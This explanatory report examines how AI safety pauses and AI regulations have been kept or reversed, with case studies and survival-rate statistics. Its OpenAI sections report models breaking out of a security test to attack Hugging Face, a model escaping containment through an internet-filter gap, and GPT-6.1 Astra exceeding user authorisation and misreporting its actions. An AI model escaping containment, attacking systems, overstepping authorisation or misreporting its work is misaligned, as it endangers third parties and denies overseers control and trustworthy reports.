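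The government also influenced a release without issuing an order. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would offer its new GPT-5.6 model first to partners approved by the government. In July Kessler said that companies now knew his agency had "tools" at its disposal if they did not take part in the government's voluntary testing programme.

Some other American export controls have lasted much longer. In Scientific American, a researcher, Swire, compares the June order to the controls on encryption products in the early 1990s, which the Clinton administration loosened later in the decade. Those controls covered a whole class of products, whereas the June order covered two models from one company, so Lutnick could settle it by negotiating with that company alone.

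### OpenAI stops and restarts

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was also preparing to release another model, Astra, which it thought might reach the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra's release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

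On 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, and noted that the company's framework had committed it to pausing at the critical level. OpenAI therefore at least partly kept its promise to pause, even though doing so delayed its work.

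OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better and monitor them more closely. The new monitoring was meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new security requirements. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised paying customers access within days. It kept the strongest hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

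OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra had reached the critical level. The case for resuming was that the company could now manage the danger, not that it had found the model less dangerous than it feared. Both the training and the release therefore count as restricted reinstatements on evidence.

However, OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. According to the Chinese news report *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), online commenters wondered whether the pause was marketing, or cover for a training run that had gone badly. 刘 also reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth, since its quarterly revenue of $6.7 billion was far below Anthropic's. Their disappointment gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, but there is no record of investors demanding that training resume.

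The August repairs did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models, 23 days after restarting the large run. The escape suggests that the new network controls were incomplete or did not cover that environment.

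By 29 September OpenAI had also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or report accurately on what it had done. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the halt but warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That release is consistent with the halt if the faults have been fixed, but in effect reverses it if they remain.

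### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On the morning of 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI companies should slow the development of their most advanced models. He warned that AI agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rivals responded the same day. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening, adding that the details needed work.

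The leaders of four competing laboratories had agreed in public within nine hours, but none of their endorsements was a safety decision, because none stopped a particular training run or release. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the statements were a bid to shape regulation in the companies' favour. Amodei argued that American companies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

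Altman also said that weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That decision didn't restrict anything dangerous either, though it may have spared OpenAI some pressure from shareholders.

Anthropic acted on the essay eleven weeks later. In August it had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. The same day, Anthropic also paused general releases until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, the company would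 also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

Anthropic's training delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. This is plausible because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its rivals have not stopped. But the delay could be useful if Anthropic uses the time to secure its systems before training a more dangerous model on them.

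### Halts that have not clearly ended

Most of these are censored cases.

| Halt | Began | Planned end | What would count as a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general access to Mythos without Fable's filters | April 2026 | None | Offering it to the public |
| OpenAI: an unnamed model that took part in the Hugging Face attack | By 1 September 2026 | None known | Running it again |
| OpenAI: training of its most powerful models | September 2026 | Unclear | Resuming before fixing the cause of the escape |
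| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Unclear | Releasing it, or a successor with the same faults |
| Anthropic: main training of its next model | By 30 November 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | Starting early, or without the promised security work |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | 30 November 2026 | When misuse filters improve | A general release without better filters |
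| Anthropic: 14-day wait before capabilities research | 30 November 2026 | None; an experiment | Using a new model sooner, or dropping the rule |

The unnamed model is the most doubtful entry. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated it, but companies also switch off research models once they have better ones. If OpenAI has no further use for it, keeping it off would be little evidence of restraint.

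If Anthropic starts training in January with the security work done, the delay won't count as a reversal, because it will have ended as planned. Its pause on releases will be harder to judge, because "better" filters is a vague standard unless the company publishes a test that they must pass. A release soon after a rival's launch, with filters that testers could defeat as easily as before, would be evidence that Anthropic had reversed the pause under pressure. A customer asking for the new model would not be enough by itself, since customers always want new models.

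Outsiders can see a release on the day it happens, but they usually learn about training only when a company chooses to tell them. OpenAI described its two-week training pause in August only after it had ended. If a company quietly restarted a training run early, its staff and any independent evaluators working inside it might be the only people who knew.

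## What has happened to the first government rules on AI?

The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 was a letter to one company, and officials withdrew it after 18 days. General rules on AI take much longer to write, but governments have weakened several of the first ones before anybody had to obey them. American officials dropped a worldwide rule on chip exports two days before companies had to comply. The European Union (EU) postponed its main duties for high-risk AI six days before the first of them were due to start, and Colorado replaced its AI law less than seven weeks before it was due to apply.

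Reversals probably cluster just before rules take effect because companies see the cost of complying most clearly then, while the people the rules would protect have not yet received benefits they would notice losing. Congress repealed most of the swaps push-out rule at the same stage. Officials who reverse a rule before it takes effect can't have learned from experience that it was unnecessary.

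| Rule | Adopted | What happened | Effect | Type of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Abolished | Full, under pressure |
| US "diffusion" rule on chips | January 2025 | Not enforced from May 2025, mostly repealed in November 2026 | Abolished, later replaced in part | Full, under pressure |
| US block on H20 chips for China | April 2025 | Lifted in July 2025 | Abolished | Full, under pressure |
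| US limits on H200-class chips for China | October 2022 | Loosened in January 2026 | Narrowed | Partial, mixed |
| Colorado's AI law | May 2024 | Postponed in 2025, rewritten in 2026 | Delayed, then replaced | Partial, under pressure |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | 2024 | Postponed in July 2026 | Delayed and slightly narrowed | Partial, mixed |
| New Orleans ban on police facial recognition | December 2020 | Rewritten in July 2022 | Replaced | Restricted reinstatement, under pressure |
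| Virginia ban on police facial recognition | 2021 | Rewritten in 2022 | Replaced | Restricted reinstatement, mixed |

### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The Conference Board, a business research group, says it mainly contained principles for governing AI, studies of the risks, protections for workers and consumers, and provisions for developers to share information about the safety of their models. The information-sharing provisions put the firmest duty on companies, requiring developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests.

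Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, just under fifteen months after Biden signed it. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), published in the Federal Register, cancelled it along with dozens of Biden's other decisions. The White House reported the revocation to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

Nobody had found in that time that advanced AI was less dangerous. According to Tech.co's *Trump Reverses Biden’s AI Safety Law* (2025), Republicans had promised the repeal before the election and called the order "dangerous". Their main complaint was that it held back innovation. This was a full reversal under political pressure, though an unusually open one, since voters had chosen a candidate who said he would do it. Neither issuing the order nor revoking it required a vote in Congress.

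The repeal did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under Biden's order. On 23 January, Trump issued a separate order, Executive Order 14179, which directed his advisers to identify actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, as the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* explains. Some of the earlier work survived. Biden's AI Safety Institute, for example, continues under a new name as CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

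### The rule that officials stopped enforcing

Developers train the most capable AI models on specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022, the United States has limited which of these chips China can buy. In its last week, the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for exports to many of them. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced models. It was partly meant to keep chips from reaching China through other countries.

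Companies had to comply by 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials complained that the rule burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier. They did not argue that the chips were less dangerous than Biden's officials had thought. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also mentions protests from industry and American allies.

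The reversal dates from 13 May 2025, when the restriction lost its force, although the announcement did not repeal any of the rule. The bureau formally removed most of it only on 19 November 2026, eighteen months later.

During those eighteen months, companies could not be sure which older requirements still applied, because the diffusion rule had restated some of them. One was a 2023 requirement for a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Quartz (2026) describes the resulting question of whether Chinese AI companies had acquired Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences, through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that the 2023 requirement remained in force, according to Greenberg Traurig. If companies had read the May 2025 announcement differently, the way officials suspended the diffusion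 rule had accidentally weakened the 2023 requirement too.

### Chip sales to China

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall within the American limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked those sales anyway, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Three months later officials assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump in person, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. The payment did not reduce the risk that the chips would end up in supercomputers, so the case is a full reversal under pressure.

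The next change covered Nvidia's H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power. Until January 2026, officials reviewed applications to sell it to China with a presumption of refusal. They now decide case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The seller must show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders, and it can ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

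The change is best classified as "mixed". The limits on American supply protect American buyers more than they reduce any danger, but the testing and screening are real safeguards. Nvidia was also selling much better chips by then, so the H200 was less of a threat to the American lead than before. Supporters of the change added that a ban would give Huawei the Chinese market. This is a serious strategic argument, but they could have made it just as easily when the limits were stricter. Nvidia had pushed hard for the sales, and Trump had announced that the government would take 25% of the proceeds.

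In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told Congress that there had so far been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 chips to China (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Three people told reporters that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster (The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

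Then in November, Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China although it still had American approval, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported. Huang had just stepped down in a scandal that involved Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Chinese company some of whose purchases may have ended up in China. Nvidia's decision is voluntary, and a new chief executive could reverse it without asking anyone, because the January rule still permits the sales.

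The government tightened its own controls in the same week. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the new rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H200s. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Lutnick judged chips sent to those five countries unusually likely to be diverted elsewhere. Officials acknowledged in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury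 and the National Security Council had written the rule.

The administration that dropped the diffusion rule has therefore adopted a new rule that serves part of the same purpose. It covers five named countries rather than most of the world, but goes further than the old rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a long-term expansion of chip controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts", which a count of the three reversals alone would not show.

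### Colorado's law

Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws on AI in May 2024. It applied to systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care, and it required the companies that make or use them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

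The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and postponed the start to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler). On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, which meant the 2024 law would never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

Colorado's replacement law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments of each system. Companies must still keep records and tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

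Colorado partly reversed its 2024 AI law under pressure. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that technology companies had warned the law would drive business out of the state. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the original law and its replacement, came to think that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he had been "a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). He may be right about the cost of the assessments. But nobody had shown that automated decisions discriminated less than legislators had feared in 2024, and no company had yet had to comply, so there was no record of how the law worked.

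Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the rewrite to wider worries about overregulation, including Trump's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own AI rules. Trump's campaign is a more plausible influence, because the EU agreement came in the same month as Colorado's vote, too late to have started the process.

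### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most of their AI laws, including some that legislators had just written. Large AI companies and investors disliked having to follow different laws in different states. Opponents included state attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors, and groups that campaign for children's safety online.

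Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter, five-year pause and then rejected it because she thought it would still endanger her state's protections for musicians and children. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Fewer than 99 senators had opposed the pause, since many who had supported it voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Supporters tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again.

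Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Colorado's was the only state law the order cited as an example.

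Colorado replaced that law five months later, but its governor and legislators had wanted to amend it since long before the order, so the order probably only added to existing pressure. Despite the order, New York's governor signed a safety law for large AI developers later that December, and California's took effect on schedule in January. In Congress, the main AI bills of late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place. Attempts to override state laws have mostly failed so far, and they don't count as reversals of the laws they targeted.

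### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams or assess loans. Companies that supply these systems must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, ruled out any pause, but on 19 November the Commission proposed a delay (Euronews, 2025). The European Parliament and the member governments agreed to it. The amending law was published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley.

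| Duty | Original start | Start after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The same marks, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
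| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, reports the new dates for high-risk systems, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports the new dates for marking content.

The stated reason for the delay was that companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, and the standards were not ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay should give companies the standards and guidelines before the duties begin. Enforcing the duties without them would have been hard on companies. But missing standards are not evidence that the systems are safe, and companies and the US government had been pressing the EU to loosen its rules for other reasons, so the delay is a mixed case. The Commission had originally proposed starting the duties soon after the standards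 were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will not start before those dates even if the standards are ready early.

The Act's main structure is intact, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes its basic approach as unchanged (*Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*). Legislators also made parts of the Act stricter. They banned additional practices and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). However, they exempted machinery from the Act's direct requirements, though the Commission can add safety requirements for AI through the separate law on machines (Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)).

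The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. The delay therefore lets more systems qualify for the exemption, and some of them may never have to comply.

The EU also abandoned the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in 2022 to help people harmed by AI sue for damages. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Like the bank capital proposal that American regulators never adopted, the directive was not yet a rule, so withdrawing it does not count as a reversal. People injured by defective software will still be able to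 seek compensation under a revised EU law on product liability, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026. That law does not cover harms such as discrimination by a hiring system, which the directive could have helped people sue over.

### Police use of facial recognition

American cities began banning police use of facial recognition in 2019, partly because the software made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces. According to a rough count in Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*, about 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020, and five more passed them in 2021. None did in 2022 or 2023, and some of the existing bans were repealed.

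The best-known reversal was in New Orleans, which banned facial recognition in December 2020. Homicides then rose, and reports for the latest two years were 67% above those for the previous two (Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022)). The police superintendent told reporters that officers needed the technology to solve these crimes. On 21 July 2022 the city council voted to allow it again, and the mayor signed the ordinance a week later (Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022)).

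Virginia banned local police from using facial recognition in July 2021 and lifted the ban in July 2022. Insurance Journal reports that the companies that make the software had increased their lobbying as crime rose.

Both places added conditions. According to Metz's *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure*, New Orleans officers must get a superior's permission and can use the software only to investigate violent crimes. Virginia requires the software to have scored at least 98% accuracy in federal tests, and police cannot arrest someone on the basis of a match alone. Virginia's case is mixed because its accuracy standard directly addresses one of the main reasons for its ban. The murders in New Orleans showed that a ban might do serious harm, but they had no bearing on how often the software picked the wrong person.

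New Orleans later considered going much further by allowing live facial recognition, which scans everyone who passes a camera. EPIC warned that it might become the first major American city to specifically allow the practice. A local nonprofit, Project NOLA, already ran a large network of such cameras. EPIC lists Virginia among the states that still bar indiscriminate live scanning.

San Francisco passed the first ban in 2019 and Boston followed in 2020. Both kept their bans through the same national rise in crime. San Francisco's voters were angry enough about crime to remove their district attorney in June 2022, so political pressure alone does not explain the difference from New Orleans. New Orleans had a far higher murder rate, and its police made the ban central to their case for more help. Those factors may explain the difference, but this is a guess, because there are so few places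 to compare. A surviving ban may also be weaker in practice than on paper. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, had asked neighbouring police forces to run facial recognition searches for them.

According to CPO Magazine, California's statewide ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the end of 2022 because legislators had given it a three-year term and the state senate failed to pass a bill to make it permanent. It does not count as a reversal here because it ended on the planned date, though the failed vote shows that some legislators thought the danger was still present.

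### California tries twice

California has moved towards stricter rules for AI developers. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to have a way to shut such a model down and to get an outside audit every year. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that it judged models by their size and cost and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models used in sensitive settings might be just as dangerous.

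OpenAI, Google, Meta and several prominent Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill. Anthropic had concluded, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The veto does not count as a reversal either, because the bill had not yet become law.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's most expensive requirements, the audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Leaving them out may help the law last, because companies have less reason to fight a law that mostly requires them to publish and follow their own policies.

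In September 2026, a week after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called for binding national safety rules. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) describes this as a reversal, but only the call for binding rules is new. OpenAI had argued against SB 1047 partly on the ground that Washington should regulate advanced AI, and in 2025 it proposed that companies work with the federal government voluntarily in return for relief from state laws. National rules would hold OpenAI's competitors to the same standard, and could spare OpenAI from stricter state laws if Congress overrode them. Support for a specific bill that included penalties and left state laws in place would be much stronger evidence that OpenAI wants to be regulated.

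## How often are safety decisions reversed, and how soon?

Governments reversed eight of the AI rules just described, seven of them within two years. These cases don't give a reversal rate, because the list leaves out the rules that survived. Researchers who start from a full list of policies, reversed or not, find that most American laws and presidential orders last for decades.

Nobody has made such a list for safety decisions. We have only some good counts of policies mostly unrelated to danger, and the cases in the preceding sections, which are few and far from a random sample.

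### Counting decisions that are still in force

Averaging the lifetimes of only the reversed decisions underestimates how long decisions last, because it omits the most durable ones. India's halt on Bt brinjal, for example, has lasted almost seventeen years and is still in place. It is a censored case, meaning that its final lifetime isn't known yet, and counting it as if it ended today would also make the estimate too low.

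Some safety decisions are still in force when a study ends, so we can't know how long they will last. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a study, and they use the hazard rate, which here means the chance that a decision still in force will be reversed in the next period. If governments repeal 10 of 100 rules in the first year and 9 of the remaining 90 in the second, the hazard rate is 10% in both years, even though the number of repeals fell.

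Hazards can be combined into a survival curve, S(t), which is the share of decisions still in force after time t. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard formula in 1958:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together", with one term for each time up to t at which a reversal occurs. In each term, d is the number of decisions reversed at that time and n is the number still in force just before it. A censored case counts towards n until the last time it was observed, and it never counts as a reversal.

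The formula assumes that cases that drop out would have been reversed at about the same rate as those that stay. That is doubtful for the suspension of Cruise's driverless permits, because a healthier company might have lobbied successfully to end it.

### Laws and presidential orders

Jordan Ragusa, a political scientist, searched legal records for repeals of the laws on a standard list of landmark acts that Congress passed between 1951 and 2006. In *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, he reports that the risk of repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes and then falls steadily.

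This fall could occur even if no individual law becomes less likely to be reversed as it ages. If Congress passes some weak laws and some strong ones, the weak ones are reversed first, which lowers the average hazard among the survivors.

Ragusa also counts a law as repealed if Congress removes a single provision, which makes big laws look less durable than they are. Before the 2010 midterm elections, he estimated a 52% chance that the next Congress would repeal some part of the new health-care law even if Democrats kept the Senate. He attributed this high figure mainly to the law's size, perhaps 1,300 provisions. Congress repealed one of them, a tax-reporting requirement, in April 2011, but the campaign to abolish the whole law failed in 2017. The peak at ten years therefore mostly reflects partial reversals.

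Major repeals are much rarer. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015), Ragusa and Birkhead found 89 between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 in each two-year Congress. This doesn't show how likely a given major law was to be repealed, because the count isn't divided by the number of major laws that Congress could have repealed. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), they add that tax laws are among the most likely to be repealed, and that Congress often repeals wartime laws soon after the war. Repealing a wartime law in peacetime is closer to a reversal based on evidence than to one made under pressure, since the danger has passed.

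The evidence covering the longest period comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who studied more than 800 state policies that American voters had decided by referendum since 1900. He chose votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Luck largely decides votes that close, so the policies that narrowly passed should otherwise resemble those that narrowly failed. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed, many of which had passed at a later attempt.

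For policies that won their vote, this implies an average chance of reversal of only about 0.25% a year. But the vote made less difference than the 80% suggests, because about half of those policies would probably have been in place anyway. Freitas-Groff also counted a policy as surviving if some version of it remained, so his figures leave out many partial reversals. He found that policies were less likely to last if they had attracted more news coverage or directly affected more people, which is a reason to expect a prominent AI law to be less durable.

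A president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress, yet most orders survive too. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) examined nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that presidents had never revoked 74% of them. The chance of revocation in the next presidential term was 11%, or roughly 3% a year. *Between Two Fires*, which covers smaller changes more fully, reports that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group.

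Many revocations only remove obsolete orders. In Thrower's earlier study of how long orders last, *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), about 23% of revocations came from a single 1986 order in which Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 obsolete ones. Lowande and Poznansky also found that presidents from the original signer's party made most revocations. Without the removal of obsolete orders, the rate of real policy reversals would be lower than 11% a term.

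For a controversial safety order, though, 11% is probably too low. Most executive orders concern routine matters, and no successor has campaigned on revoking them. The data also end in January 2021, four years before Donald Trump cancelled Joe Biden's decisions en masse. New presidents revoked fewer orders after earlier changes of party. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's when he took office in 2017.

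### Company promises and local moratoria

The closest thing to a full count of voluntary promises covers corporate climate targets. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) identified 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse-gas emissions by 2020. They included only targets that covered at least 80% of a company's main emissions and ran for more than three years. Of these companies, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (8%) missed them, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them.

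Some of the companies that went silent had replaced their target with a more ambitious one, so they shouldn't all count as failures. Jiang and colleagues could work out the result for the silent companies with targets for total emissions, and 63% of these would have missed. If the same was true of all 320, about 28% of the 1,041 companies fell short. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 8% to 39%. The comparison with AI is loose, because these companies promised to achieve something by a date, whereas most AI promises are to refrain from something indefinitely.

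The study also shows how collecting cases from the news can mislead. Journalists covered 48 of the successes, three of the failures and none of the disappearances. Anyone relying on press reports would have concluded that 94% of companies kept their promises. All three companies whose failures made the news had admitted them in their own reports.

Local moratoria on data centres should eventually provide a better test, because they are numerous and similar. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) lists 222 enacted or proposed moratoria on data centres and energy projects in 30 American states. Their median length, where one was stated, was a year. Bommarito describes three ways they end. Social Circle, Georgia, replaced its moratorium with permanent permit rules after about four months. The moratoria in Douglas and Troup counties, also in Georgia, appear to have expired without a replacement.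 Other governments lift a moratorium early, sometimes because the developer has given up.

He doesn't say how many ended in each way, and the dataset's *Frequently Asked Questions* still lists tracking the outcomes as future work. Even with a perfect record, most outcomes would still be unknown, since local governments adopted 130 of the moratoria in the first four months of 2026. Many of the one-year halts are scheduled to end between January and April 2027.

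### The cases in one table

The table below covers the decisions from the preceding sections that can be dated and classified. Each lifetime runs from adoption to the main step in the reversal. A plus sign marks a censored case, for which the table gives the decision's age on 5 December 2026 or when it was last observed. "Restricted" means restricted reinstatement.

| Decision | Field | Legal form | Lasted | Extent | Reason |
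|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of Sam Altman (doubtful case) | AI | Company decision | 4 days | Full | Pressure |
| Elevidys, all shipments | Medicine | Company decision | Under a week | Partial | Pressure |
| OpenAI, some model training | AI | Company decision | 2 weeks | Restricted | Evidence |
| OpenAI, largest training run | AI | Company decision | Over 2 weeks | Restricted | Evidence |
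| OpenAI, release of Astra | AI | Company decision | 27 days | Restricted | Evidence |
| Ponatinib | Medicine | Company decision | 7 weeks | Restricted | Mixed |
| Anthropic, public release of Mythos | AI | Company decision | 9 weeks | Restricted | Evidence |
| Recombinant DNA | Biology | Scientists' pledge | 7 months | Restricted | Evidence |
| Full version of GPT-2 | AI | Company decision | 9 months | Full | Evidence |
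| Bird-flu research | Biology | Scientists' pledge | 1 year | Restricted | Unclear |
| Natalizumab | Medicine | Company decision | 16 months | Restricted | Evidence |
| Alosetron | Medicine | Company decision | 19 months | Restricted | Mixed |
| Doxylamine | Medicine | Company decision | 30 years | Full | Evidence |
| Anthropic, Mythos without Fable's filters | AI | Company decision | 8 months+ | In force | – |
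| Elevidys, patients who cannot walk | Medicine | Company decision, then licence | 17 months+ | In force | – |
| Vioxx | Medicine | Company decision | 22 years+ | In force | – |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | AI | Public order | 18 days | Restricted | Mixed |
| ChatGPT in Italy | AI | Public order | 4 weeks | Restricted | Evidence |
| DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts | Biology | Public order | 7 months | Restricted | Evidence |
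| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Biology | Public order | 3 years | Restricted | Mixed |
| EU approvals of GM crops | Crops | Informal block | 5 years | Restricted | Mixed |
| Kenya's GM ban | Crops | Public order | 10 years | Full | Mixed |
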